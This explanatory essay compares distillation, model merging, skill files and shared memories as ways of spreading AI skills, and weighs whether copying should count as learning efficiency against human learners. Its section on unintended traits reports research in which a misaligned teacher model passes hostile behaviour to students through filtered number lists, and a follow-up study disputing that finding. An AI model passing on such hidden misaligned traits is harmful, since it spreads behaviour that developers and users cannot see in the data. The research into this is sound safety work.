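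Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training under four ways of counting the teacher's computation. They counted none of it, only the computation for running the teacher, only the computation for training it, or both. When they counted the teacher's training, the best distilled student was always worse than an ordinary model trained with the same total computation. A developer who wants one model and has no teacher would therefore get a better model by training it directly.

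When the teacher's compute was not counted, distillation beat ordinary training, but only up to a certain amount of student training, which was greater for larger students. Ordinary training then caught up, because a student with plenty of text can learn from it directly and no longer needs an imperfect teacher's predictions. These results are about predicting web text, which is plentiful, so they don't contradict the savings from distilling a skill first found through trial and error in reinforcement learning.

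If a teacher serves several students, its cost can be spread across them. Let T be the cost of training the teacher, S the cost of training one student in the ordinary way, and D the cost of distilling one student to the same level, including the cost of running the teacher. For n students, ordinary training costs nS and distillation costs T + nD. Distillation is cheaper when

T + nD < nS, or n > T/(S − D)

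With T = 100, S = 30 and D = 10, this gives n > 100/20, so distillation needs more than five students:

| Students | Ordinary training | Distillation | Distillation, per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| 6 | 180 | 160 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 600 | 300 | 15 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 1,100 | 11 |

Training each student takes at least D, however many students there are. If D is as large as S, as it is at Busbridge and colleagues' crossover, the formula gives no break-even point. Beyond that crossover, distillation saves nothing, even if the teacher is already trained and there are a million students.

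The n in this formula counts separately trained students, not running instances. With these figures, a developer training ten students would use 200 units in total and could then copy each student 1,000 times, which brings the total down to 0.02 units per instance. Most of this reduction comes from copying. Distillation is useful when users need different models, such as a small one for phones and a larger one for servers, because if they could all run the same model, the developer would have no reason to distill it.

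### Many specialists, one student

Developers also distill several teachers into one student. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) proposed doing this on-policy as an alternative to merging, and *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. The developer first trains a general model on example answers. Teams then train separate copies of it by reinforcement learning, each on one skill. Finally, the general model, now the student, attempts tasks of every kind, and the specialist for each kind grades those attempts.

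Ma and colleagues tested this on math, following instructions and fixing real software, using a model with 30 billion weights. They measured how much of the specialists' improvement each method passed on:

| Method | Share of the specialists' improvement |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 94% |
| Joint training | 88% |
| Merging by adding task vectors | 86% |
| Training on the specialists' written answers | 82% |
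| Training on one skill after another | 78% |
| Merging by plain averaging | 33% |

They also applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. On seven tests, the student's scores ranged from 2.2 points below its teachers' in following instructions to 1.8 points above them in competition math.

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, made a similar change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing joint reinforcement learning entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists. The developers compare the student's and teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because comparing only the token that the student chose gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. Saving more than 100,000 probabilities for each position would take too much storage, so they save each teacher's last internal signals and use its final layer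 to recalculate the probabilities when needed.

Wu and colleagues included distillation in their comparison of merging and joint training, and found smaller differences. In their smaller model, the distilled student scored 47.3 on instruction following, close to the specialist's 49.0 and well above the merged model's 41.0. But in math it scored 57.5, below the merged model's 61.6. The merged model could combine what the math and science specialists had learned, while the student copied only the math specialist on math problems. Averaged over all eight tests, distillation scored 0.4 points below merging and 1.0 above joint training. In the larger model, distillation had the lowest average of the three methods.

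Distilling the five specialists took 741 GPU-hours, about a seventh of the time needed to train them. Training and distillation took 5,960 GPU-hours in total, nearly twice the 3,042 for joint training.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether combining skills made new problems solvable. The distilled, merged and jointly trained models all beat the base model in competition math with one attempt per problem, but none was distinguishable from it with 32 attempts. They were more reliable at finding solutions that the base model could already find occasionally. That is valuable to a user who wants one correct answer, but on this test it added no capability beyond what the base model could reach with more attempts.

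### Why the teacher and student still need to be close

Training can fail even if the loss allows any two models to be teacher and student. Ma and colleagues replaced their math specialist with a much larger and stronger model that had a different training history, and the student got worse. It scored 51.6 on one math competition, compared with 54.5 before any distillation and 65.3 with the original teacher. With another version of the loss, its score fell below 1%. The outside teacher assigned such low probabilities to the student's attempts that it penalized almost everything, and the penalties carried little information about what the student should do instead.

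Even specialists trained from a shared base can drift too far for plain on-policy distillation to work well. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) tested it with medical, legal, financial and instruction-following specialists. With one base model, the student gained an average of 47% of the specialists' improvement. With another, the average was −16%, because the score on medical questions fell from 44.1 to 5.2. First training the student on example answers raised the second figure to 37%. Starting from a merged version of the specialists raised it to 81%, and the medical score ended slightly above where it had begun.

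Merging and distillation can therefore work together. The merged model starts close to all its teachers, and distillation then repairs what merging damaged. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* also merges first and then distills, using specialists that handle images and text. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, also worked on specialists that had moved far from their shared starting point. In a test with five skills, their method passed on 95.7% of the average improvement, and 97.5% after extra training on the skills that still lagged.

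A developer can also repeat the cycle. Ma and colleagues trained new math and instruction-following specialists from their distilled student, then distilled those. The student's share of the original specialists' improvement rose from 94% to 99%. This required more reinforcement learning for the new specialists, so the gain came from further search as well as from sharing.

A model's earlier version can be its teacher. Thinking Machines trained a model on a company's internal documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. A company could alternate between the two kinds of training to keep a model up to date without losing old skills.

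### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

A student may also pick up something other than the intended skill. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers, then trained a second copy of the same original model on them. When asked for its favorite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They call the effect subliminal learning.

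More worrying traits spread the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of normal teachers. When students trained instead on correct solutions to school math problems, filtered to remove any sign of bad behavior, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

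Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a teacher and a student model that start from the same weights. If the teacher takes one small training step toward some trait, and the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject, the student's weights can't move against the teacher's change and will almost always move partly along it. In effect, the student picks up some of the teacher's task vector from data unrelated to the task. In the experiments, this happened only when the two models had the same base or closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because they share their initial weights, but other mismatched pairs could not.

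Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. They repeated the animal experiments on models with public weights and found that the effect depended on the size, or rank, of the adapter used to train the student. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The effect also depended on the text at the start of the conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when this text matched the training text, but in only 13% when the researchers removed it, not far above the 9% of an untrained model.

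The two sets of results are compatible, although this makes subliminal learning look fragile. Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, whose training procedure Nief and colleagues could not examine. The theorem is not limited to adapters, but it covers only one small step and does not establish how strong a trait will be after thousands of them. The original researchers cautioned, according to Nature Asia, that favorite animals and trees are simple traits and that the mechanism remains unclear.

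A shared base makes on-policy distillation more stable, but it also makes hidden traits easier to pass on. Cloud and colleagues' student models trained on text that the teacher had written, so the rates at which they picked up traits don't necessarily apply when the teacher only grades the student's own attempts. A developer who distills ten specialists into one model still has good reason to test each specialist for other traits as well as its skill, and to record which models produced the training data.

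### When the student belongs to a competitor

Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so a company can learn from a model it doesn't own. In 2026 this became a dispute between the United States and China. In September, three US security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated methods for using American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and company disclosures.

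Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

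In the break-even formula, the American company has paid T, and the Chinese company pays only D plus the price of using the service. With the earlier figures, the Chinese company spends 10 units instead of 30, even if it trains only one student. Distillation could therefore weaken the effect of US limits on selling advanced chips to China, as Reuters points out. The limits restrict how much computing a Chinese developer can do itself, but distillation lets it benefit from computing done elsewhere.

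The two companies together have still used T + D, or 110 units, though an observer who looked only at the Chinese company's chips would conclude that it had found a training method three times as efficient. The advantage is also smaller than in distillation within one company. Customers of an online service are mostly limited to training their student on the model's text, because they usually can't see the probabilities behind it and can't have the model grade every token of the student's attempts.

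### Skill files

A company can also share a skill by writing it down, without changing any weights. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with example documents or small programs. The tax company might have a file on depreciating farm equipment, with the steps, the common mistakes and a program for the arithmetic. An instance that gets such a case loads the file into its context and works from it. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) cites an analysis of 40,285 published skills, which found that the main file is typically short enough to fit in a model's context alongside the model's plans and tool descriptions.

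*SkillsBench* (2026) compared AI agents on the same tasks with no skill files, with files that people had selected, and with files that a model had written. The selected files raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points in three setups, while the model-written files lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

In other tests, the selected files also improved results, and the results for model-written files were less negative. In the financial tasks of *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), with 5,280 evaluations per condition, agents averaged 0.366 without files, 0.528 with selected files and 0.371 with files they wrote themselves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points for model-written files on SkillsBench. It also reports that focused files of moderate length improved results by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation lowered them by 2.9.

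The benefit also depends on what the files contain. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, the selected files raised scores by 0.278 for building investment portfolios but by only 0.054 for analyzing companies. The portfolio files included tested programs that calculated the answer once an agent supplied the right inputs. Part of what looks like a shared skill is therefore a tool that agents can use without knowing the method.

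The poor results for model-written files come from experiments that gave the writer little or no practice at the task. In *SkillsBench*, one instance was told to write a file from a description of the task, without solving it, and a fresh instance then used the file. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents had to write a file, reload it and finish the original task, all within 12 turns. These experiments show that a model gains little by writing down what it already knows, but they don't test whether an instance that has prepared 500 farm returns could write a useful guide for other instances.

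Skill files can also cause problems in real work that isolated tasks don't show. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a test in software projects where the files brought limited gains and sometimes made results worse, because their advice conflicted with how the project worked. As a library grows, an agent can also choose the wrong file partway through a job, a problem that *SkillJuror* (2026) notes in earlier research. Copying a trained model exactly avoids the need to write and choose files, but a person can't read and correct billions of weights as they can a file.

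### Shared memories of past tasks

A company can save what happened on each job instead of asking a model for general advice. After an instance finishes a tax return, the software stores the client's situation, the steps taken and any correction from the tax authority. When one of the other 9,999 instances gets a similar client, a search adds the most relevant records to its context, which can help it avoid a mistake the first instance made a day earlier.

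Raw records are long and much of their content applies to only one client, so newer systems turn them into skill files. *From Anatomy to Smells* describes SkillClaw, which looks for recurring behavior in the records of agents' work and revises the files accordingly. *SkillJuror* mentions SkillGen, which uses both successful and failed attempts, so a file can include warnings as well as steps. *FinSkillBench* suggests that files might be more useful if agents could keep, test and correct them over many tasks, but does not test this idea.

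Files and memories are less prone than distillation to passing on hidden traits. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the hidden signals passed on only through training. When a model just read the same number lists in its context, its animal preferences did not change. Text in the context can still contain errors or bad advice.

### The cost of reading it again

A model that has learned a skill through training can use it without further reading. A file has to be in the context every time. If writing the file costs W, reading it once costs r, and each of n instances uses it u times, the cost of sharing the skill is

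cost per instance = W/n + r × u

Adding instances shrinks the first term but not the second. Sharing a skill through text moves much of the compute it requires from training to inference, where that compute isn't amortized across instances.

Suppose the guide to farm equipment is 2,000 tokens long and the model has 70 billion weights. At 2 FLOP per weight per token, reading the guide takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training the model on 100 million tokens of examples would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 150,000 times as much. If the company sees 500 such cases a year, the file uses far less compute. If 10,000 instances each handle 100 cases, reading the file uses nearly seven times as much compute as training, assuming that both methods work equally well. The file is also easier to update, because the company can edit one line when the rules change, and every instance has the new rule the next time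 it opens the file.

A server can avoid most of the rereading by saving work from the first reading. As a model reads, each of its layers calculates numbers called activations for every token. The server keeps some of these in a cache so the model can refer back to earlier text without reprocessing it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes saving this cache to disk and reusing it for any later request that begins with the same text. One part of the cache takes up about eight times as much space as the rest, so the server can also leave that part out and recalculate it when needed. For the larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, this means reprocessing the last 7,808 tokens (a window of 128 tokens in each of 61 layers). With a 100,000-token handbook, the server would still avoid over 92% of the reading.

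Sharing the cache saves instances from each processing the same text, but it adds no information to that text. Only the model that produced the cache can use it. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that chatbots often use a separate small model for side tasks, such as deciding whether to search the web. The small model can't use the main model's cache, so it has to process the whole conversation again. DeepSeek's developers gave these tasks to the main model instead.

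In a small experiment to find where a hidden preference was located, Nief and colleagues passed the preference from one model to another through activations instead of text. They copied activations from a model with an animal adapter into the same base model without the adapter, which was reading a different opening text. The second model then showed the preference, although its weights had not changed. Copying the activations at the last token before the answer did not work, so the signal apparently needed further processing by later layers. The experiment passed on only a simple preference between two versions of one model. Two unrelated models would face the same obstacle as an adapter moved to a different base.

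## Humans share skills too: choosing a fair comparison

People shared skills through text long before AI agents had skill files. An accountant can learn depreciation from a textbook instead of inventing the method, but each accountant still has to study it.

A human skill therefore has two costs. If D is the cost of discovering the method, A is the cost of learning it from others, and n people learn it, then

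cost per person = D/n + A

Suppose experts spent 10,000 hours working out how to handle a complicated part of the tax code, and a trainee can learn the result in 100 hours. If the experts' time is divided equally among 100 trainees, the total is 200 hours per trainee. With a million trainees, it is 100.01 hours. Writing, teaching and culture can spread the discovery time across so many people that very little of it falls on each one, but every trainee still has to study. Better teaching can shorten that study but not eliminate it. A new instance of a trained model doesn't need to study at all, because the skill comes with the copied file.

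### What every learner pays again

Sotala's 2012 figures for raising a child were two to three decades and up to $252,000. The cost has since risen, and CBS News' *Raising a child now costs over $300,000 in the U.S., study finds* gives an estimate of $303,418 over 18 years for 2026, excluding college. Raising a thousand children would therefore cost about $300 million, in the same range as developing a leading AI system from scratch. This comparison is rough because the estimate covers living costs such as groceries and child care but excludes government spending on schools. Once an AI system has been developed, however, adding an instance requires only chips to run it, whereas each additional child costs about as much to raise as the first.

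Speech is also slow. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) found that speakers convey roughly 39 bits per second in each of the 17 languages studied, because faster languages put less information into each syllable. Researchers recorded ten native speakers of each language reading 15 short texts aloud, then multiplied syllables per second by the average information per syllable. At 39 bits per second, Hinton's 100-bit sentence would take about two and a half seconds to say.

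People act on information even more slowly. In a survey discussed in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Zheng and Meister found that tasks as different as typing and memorizing run at around 10 bits per second. They counted only information that changes the outcome, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not.

A teacher can get around the limit on speaking by recording a 100-hour course once and sending it to a million trainees. The trainees still have to spend 100 million hours between them listening to it.

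An experiment shows how the time needed to reuse inherited knowledge grows as that knowledge accumulates. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) had students combine simple items into tools, and tools into better tools, to build virtual totem poles in a computer game. Some students played in chains of four, with 25 minutes each. Each player after the first inherited the previous player's complete list of successful recipes, but had to make the items again before using them. This rebuilding took 20% of the session for the second player in a chain and 35% for the fourth.

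Other students played four sessions alone, carrying their own recipes from one session to the next. By the fourth session they had more items to rebuild than the fourth player in a chain, but they took only 3.2 minutes to rebuild them, while the chain player took 8.7. The recipes passed down the chain without error, so the difference came from practice and from things the recipes left out, such as combinations that had failed. Derex and colleagues note that players who inherited finished tools instead of recipes could have started innovating immediately. Copying a model's weights is more like inheriting finished tools than inheriting recipes.

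If rebuilding skills takes longer in every generation, learners could eventually spend all their time catching up. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) describes how inventors can respond to a similar burden by studying for longer or specializing more narrowly. Both responses reduce what each person can invent alone, so inventors have to rely more on teams.

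### Larger groups and more contact

A larger population makes D/n smaller and may also find better methods. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 small-scale societies. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools they had and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. This is only a correlation, but the societies' risk of losing their food supply did not explain it.

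Experiments give mixed results. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues that used tasks such as tying complex knots. Groups in which each newcomer could learn from five people improved much more over generations than chains in which each newcomer could learn from only one person.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper planes. Participants saw every plane built by the one, two or four people in the previous generation. Over eight generations, flight distance increased by 1.21 meters in the one-person chains but did not reliably improve in the larger groups. The larger groups had better planes to copy at the start, but they copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes were too many to hold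 in memory. In the knot experiment, learners could pick out the most successful person and ignore the rest.

Contact with outsiders can partly make up for having a small population. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* simulated a population of 200 that gained tools from a neighboring population of up to 2,000, even though people rarely moved between them. But constant contact isn't always best. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which six people tried to discover virtual chemical compounds. They made more progress when they worked in pairs and occasionally swapped partners than when all six worked together.

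All of these groups pass on discoveries, and the right group size and amount of contact can help them discover more, but newcomers still have to do the learning themselves.

### The genome as a copied file

Humans do pass on their DNA by direct copying. Each child starts with a genome assembled from those copies and needs no lessons to use it. Whatever the genome contains took billions of years to evolve, and that time is shared across everyone alive.

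Some people consider evolution our pretraining, so they think a fair comparison would add it to the human side or leave pretraining off the AI side. *The data black hole at the center of AI* replies that a 3-gigabyte genome, very little of which codes for proteins, can't hold learned weights. The genome's 3 billion letters would actually fit in 750 megabytes, because DNA has only four letters and each needs 2 bits. Storing even one bit for each of the roughly 100 trillion connections Patel counts in the brain would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times as much.

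A short program can generate a long list of numbers, so the genome could still specify much of the brain's wiring if the wiring follows regular rules. Parts of the genome that don't code for proteins can matter too, because some control when and where genes are active. But a short program can't reproduce trillions of connection strengths that depend on the details of past experience. The genome is therefore too small to hold a store of facts and skills comparable to a model's weights, but it could hold a way of learning.

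Patel thinks evolution probably found good loss functions, which define what a learner tries to improve, as well as good settings for learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that the loss functions were more important. Curiosity may be one example. Agent57, a game-playing program, used rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped it beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games. Some of these games are very hard for a program rewarded only for scoring.

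Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why new skills take so much data after pretraining. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but AI developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading instructions for a single skill. The model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

### What a learner already knows

In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Samuel Knoche agrees that "evolution" is an incomplete explanation until someone says what the genome provides. His explanation relies more on priors, the expectations a learner has before starting a task. Some are inherited, but people acquire many early in life. A child who hears the word "zebra" already knows what an animal is and what stripes are, so she has little left to learn except the name.

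The comparisons that make AI look worst often involve a program that starts without the everyday knowledge that people have. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then roughly 13,300 years of play against versions of itself. A person can become competitive in under a year, but already knows what a soldier and a wall are before starting.

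Useful priors may not require much data. Knoche cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns before showing it any ordinary text. Each pattern was a grid whose cells changed according to a hidden rule, so the model had to work out the rule to predict what came next. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation. It also did better than a model that was first trained on ten times as much web text.

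Knoche points to programs that need little real data because they practice in imagined situations or replay old experience. Byrnes, who accepts that drivers bring years of experience to their first lesson, replies that such practice helps an engineer who is short of data but is little help in understanding humans. If the game-playing program AlphaZero had played only 100 of its 40 million practice games for real and imagined the rest, he would still count all 40 million. A person replaying a memory also isn't paying attention to anything new, so the replay takes time that could have gone to new experience.

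He also rejects the idea that the brain is simply a very large language model. Among other differences, people keep learning throughout their lives, and he thinks they plan and learn in ways that current models do not.

The two disagree most about computation. Byrnes guesses that a better algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip. Knoche expects training to need at least a thousand times the computation that the best such chip can provide, because most methods that save data use extra computation. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could match a human at driving after about two years of varied driving experience. Nobody has run that test, and it allows far more driving than the 30 hours in Byrnes's version.

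Priors are a good explanation for why a trainee needs so few examples of a new skill, but the trainee needed earlier learning to acquire them. A fair comparison should therefore count both the model's pretraining and the trainee's childhood, or neither.

### Three comparisons for one skill

Tax preparation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The tax company's model learned from two million returns, using 10²¹ FLOP. Suppose a trainee needs 300 practice returns at 20 minutes each, or 100 hours. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as Davidson and Houlden assume, this practice takes 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Both figures exclude the general learning that the model and the trainee had already done.

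The company could be compared with one person, with a million people who have all learned the same skill, or with a profession whose members specialize. For the last comparison, suppose tax work consists of 50 skills that are equally hard to learn. Each of a million preparers learns two, the basics and one specialty, while the company trains its model on all 50.

| AI side | Human side | AI's learning (FLOP) | Humans' learning (FLOP) | Which side uses less |
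|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one skill | One person, one skill | 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | The person, by a factor of about 3 |
| A million instances, one skill | A million people, the same skill | 10²¹ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | The AI, by a factor of 360,000 |
| A million instances, all 50 skills | A million people, two skills each | 5 × 10²² | 7.2 × 10²⁶ | The AI, by a factor of about 14,000 |

The person used less computation than the model, but the difference is small enough that a different estimate of the brain's computation could erase it. The difference in data is much larger, since the model needed nearly 7,000 times as many returns. Including general education widens the gap in computation. If the base model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the trainee is 20 years old, the model has used about 16 times as much computation as the trainee.

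If we compare a million people with a million AI instances, the AI is far ahead because each person has to put in the same 100 hours. But the people could all practice on the same 300 returns, so human society would still need far fewer different examples to teach the skill, even though it would do vastly more work studying them.

If every preparer had to learn all 50 skills, the AI's advantage would again be 360,000. Specialization makes it 25 times smaller, because preparers don't have to learn what their colleagues already know. The table leaves out the extra work of referring clients from one specialist to another.

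The profession can have an advantage when a skill is new. Suppose the tax authority introduces a form that only 300 clients need in its first year. A specialist could learn it from those cases and write a guide for the rest of the profession. A model that needs two million examples couldn't learn it by training on those cases, though it might manage with the specialist's guide. Knoche expects people to keep an advantage in work that changes faster than developers can train models for it, as long as automating it also costs more than the wages it would save. In other work, he thinks AI could replace workers quickly even if it always needed 100 times as much data as they do, because a second instance requires only the computation to run it.

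Forecasters such as Davidson and Houlden want to know how much more efficient training could become, so a yardstick based on the brain uses the first comparison, one model against one person. One person's brain is useful evidence because it shows that a physical system can reach expert skill with about 10²⁴ FLOP of learning. A million people add no further evidence of that kind. Running ten million AI instances instead of one million would make the advantage over a fixed human workforce ten times larger without changing how the model learns.

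Comparing a million instances with one person would be worse than comparing one instance with one person, because it would count sharing for the AI and ignore it for humans. The one-to-one comparison still includes some sharing on both sides, since the person learned from teachers and books and the model learned from text that people wrote. The person's lifetime total also starts at birth, so it includes the priors a child acquires early. It leaves out the evolution that produced the genome, just as the model's total leaves out the failed experiments researchers ran while finding its learning algorithm.

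## Arguments for and against counting shared skills as learning efficiency

A comparison between one model and one person leaves out copying. Someone might object that copying is a large part of what makes AI good at learning, so a comparison without it is unfair to AI. The objection rests on a short argument:

1. Efficiency is output divided by the resources that went into it.
2. The output that matters from learning is skilled workers.
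3. Sharing a skill produces more skilled workers from the same amount of training.
4. Sharing therefore makes learning more efficient.

### The case for counting

This argument uses the ordinary definition of efficiency, and its claim about sharing is simple arithmetic. The tax company gets one tax preparer from 10²¹ FLOP of training if it can't copy the model, and 10,000 if it can. The argument therefore depends on whether skilled workers are the right output to count.

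One good reason to count shared skills as learning efficiency is that employers pay for training to have trained staff. If a hospital found a course that taught 50 nurses to read a scan for the effort it now takes to teach one, people would naturally say its nurses were learning more efficiently. Copying a skill between AI instances brings a much larger saving of the same kind.

Hinton comes closest to this position, though he doesn't make the argument himself. He thinks digital computers at a large scale probably acquire knowledge much better than brains do, for two reasons. Digital copies can pool what they learn, which is why he thinks chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard algorithm for working out how each weight contributed to an error, which he says scales much better than any method yet found for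 analog hardware. But the advantage of backpropagation has nothing to do with sharing, and the claim about chatbots is about the total amount learned. A system can learn more in total while learning less from each example.

Counting workers also has the odd result that a model's learning efficiency changes with customer demand. Suppose the tax company wins new clients in March and doubles its instances to 20,000. Each instance's share of the training falls by half, so by this standard the model has become twice as efficient at learning, even though its training ended months earlier. If the clients leave in May, its learning efficiency falls again. A defender could answer that a university's cost per graduate also falls when it enrolls more students, and that economists call this efficiency. But economists mean that the university is making better use of its resources, not that its students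 learn faster.

### The case against counting

The opposing argument starts from the learner instead of the workforce:

1. Learning efficiency describes how well a learner turns experience into skill.
2. Copying happens after the learner has acquired the skill.
3. With more chips, a lab could run more copies of the same model, although its learning algorithm would be no better.
4. The gain from copying therefore belongs to deployment.

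François Chollet, an AI researcher, gave the idea of efficient learning a precise form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks. For each task, the score is roughly

score = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the trained system performs. Priors are the information about the task that the system had before training, and experience is the relevant new information it received during training. Generalization difficulty is high when new cases require more than the training cases did. Chollet measures the other three relative to the length of the shortest program that would do the task well.

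Suppose the shortest program for preparing tax returns has 1,000 bits. (A real one would be far longer, and no general method can find it.) If an untrained model already contains 100 of those bits and training supplies the other 900, its priors are 0.1 and its experience is 0.9. The simplest program that handles all the practice returns might still lack 400 bits that new returns require, which makes the generalization difficulty 0.4. With skill set to 1, the score is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4. A slower learner, which has to see much of the same information again, might have an experience of 1.9 and a score of 0.2.

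A copy of the trained model starts with all 1,000 bits, so its priors are 1 and its experience is 0. It already has everything it needs to handle new returns, so the generalization difficulty is 0, and so is the score. Chollet notes that any system that starts out able to do a task would score poorly. He calls a trained network with fixed weights a "skill program", a product of learning, and applies the term "intelligence" only to the system that produced it. Copying makes more skill programs, but the formula has no term for the number of copies.

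Chollet leaves room for other definitions. He suggests that researchers could also measure how much computation, time, energy or risk a learner needs, though none of these alternatives divides the total by the number of copies. Others question whether his definition captures intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's benchmark, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, might measure only a talent for that kind of puzzle. These objections to a theory of intelligence needn't defeat the case against counting copies, which relies only on the narrower idea of efficient learning.

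Extra chips can also help a single learner, because a developer can use them to reuse the same data more thoroughly and so improve sample efficiency. A gain that depends on chips can therefore still be a gain in learning. But using chips to run additional copies doesn't change what the learner can do or add to the training compute, whereas using them for training does both.

Patel separates learning efficiency from deployment advantage in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he argues that models are poor learners but good business because billions of sessions share the cost of training. If sharing counted as learning efficiency, the same model would be both an inefficient learner and an efficient one. He also suspects that labs have made little progress on sample efficiency in the last few years and have mostly given their models more and better data. Training data per session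 would be a poor test of this suspicion, because it could have fallen sharply over the same period simply because more people used the models. *What fully automated firms will look like* makes a similar distinction, describing copying, merging and distillation as collective advantages that "have nothing to do with raw IQ".

A deployment advantage can still be very large. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, by Erdil and Besiroglu, describes an economy in which AI systems manufacture chips, with half the chips used for training and half for running the AIs. More chips mean more copies, and more training makes each copy more productive. The stock of chips would become infinite after about 3.1 units of time, while with no further training it would grow only about fivefold in that time. The model assumes that chips never wear out and that further training always makes the AIs more productive,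 so it shows a tendency and is not a forecast.

### A slow learner with a million copies

Suppose an AI needs a million examples to learn a skill and can run as a million copies. A second learner needs only 100 examples, but nobody can copy it.

| | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed for a skill | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Workers who then have the skill | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Examples per worker | 1 | 100 |
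| Time to learn a new skill, at 1,000 examples a day | 1,000 days | 2.4 hours |

Dividing by the number of workers makes the slow learner 100 times more efficient than the fast learner, which is otherwise 10,000 times more efficient. Once both have a skill, the slow learner's copies will do far more work, and the per-worker figure reflects this. But the figure doesn't show that the slow learner will take almost three years to master the next skill. If that skill goes out of date in two years, the million copies will never use it.

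This case resembles a real disagreement about AI research. Some forecasters expect labs to train an AI researcher by brute force and then have a million copies discover how to learn as efficiently as people do. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds this very implausible and compares it to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but plans to make it up in volume. He argues that people have worked on the problem for decades and that the copies would lack a child's basic learning abilities.

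Volume can work better in research than in the joke, though. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a better learning algorithm, a million independent attempts will produce ten successes on average, and every copy can then use the best one. The attempts have to differ, because a million copies trying the same idea amount to one attempt, and there has to be a reliable test to identify the successes. Patel's doubt has more force if each attempt must build on lessons from the previous one, because slow learners struggle most with that.

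If the search succeeded, AI would learn more efficiently. But the improvement would come from the new algorithm, and a lab with only one copy would see the same improvement in that copy.

### A skill needed once

Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the exchange showed why people disagree about how soon AI will transform the economy. It isn't worthwhile for a lab to build one training process for the particular way it prepares slides, then another for its next small task. Human workers are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a colleague's comments or their own practice.

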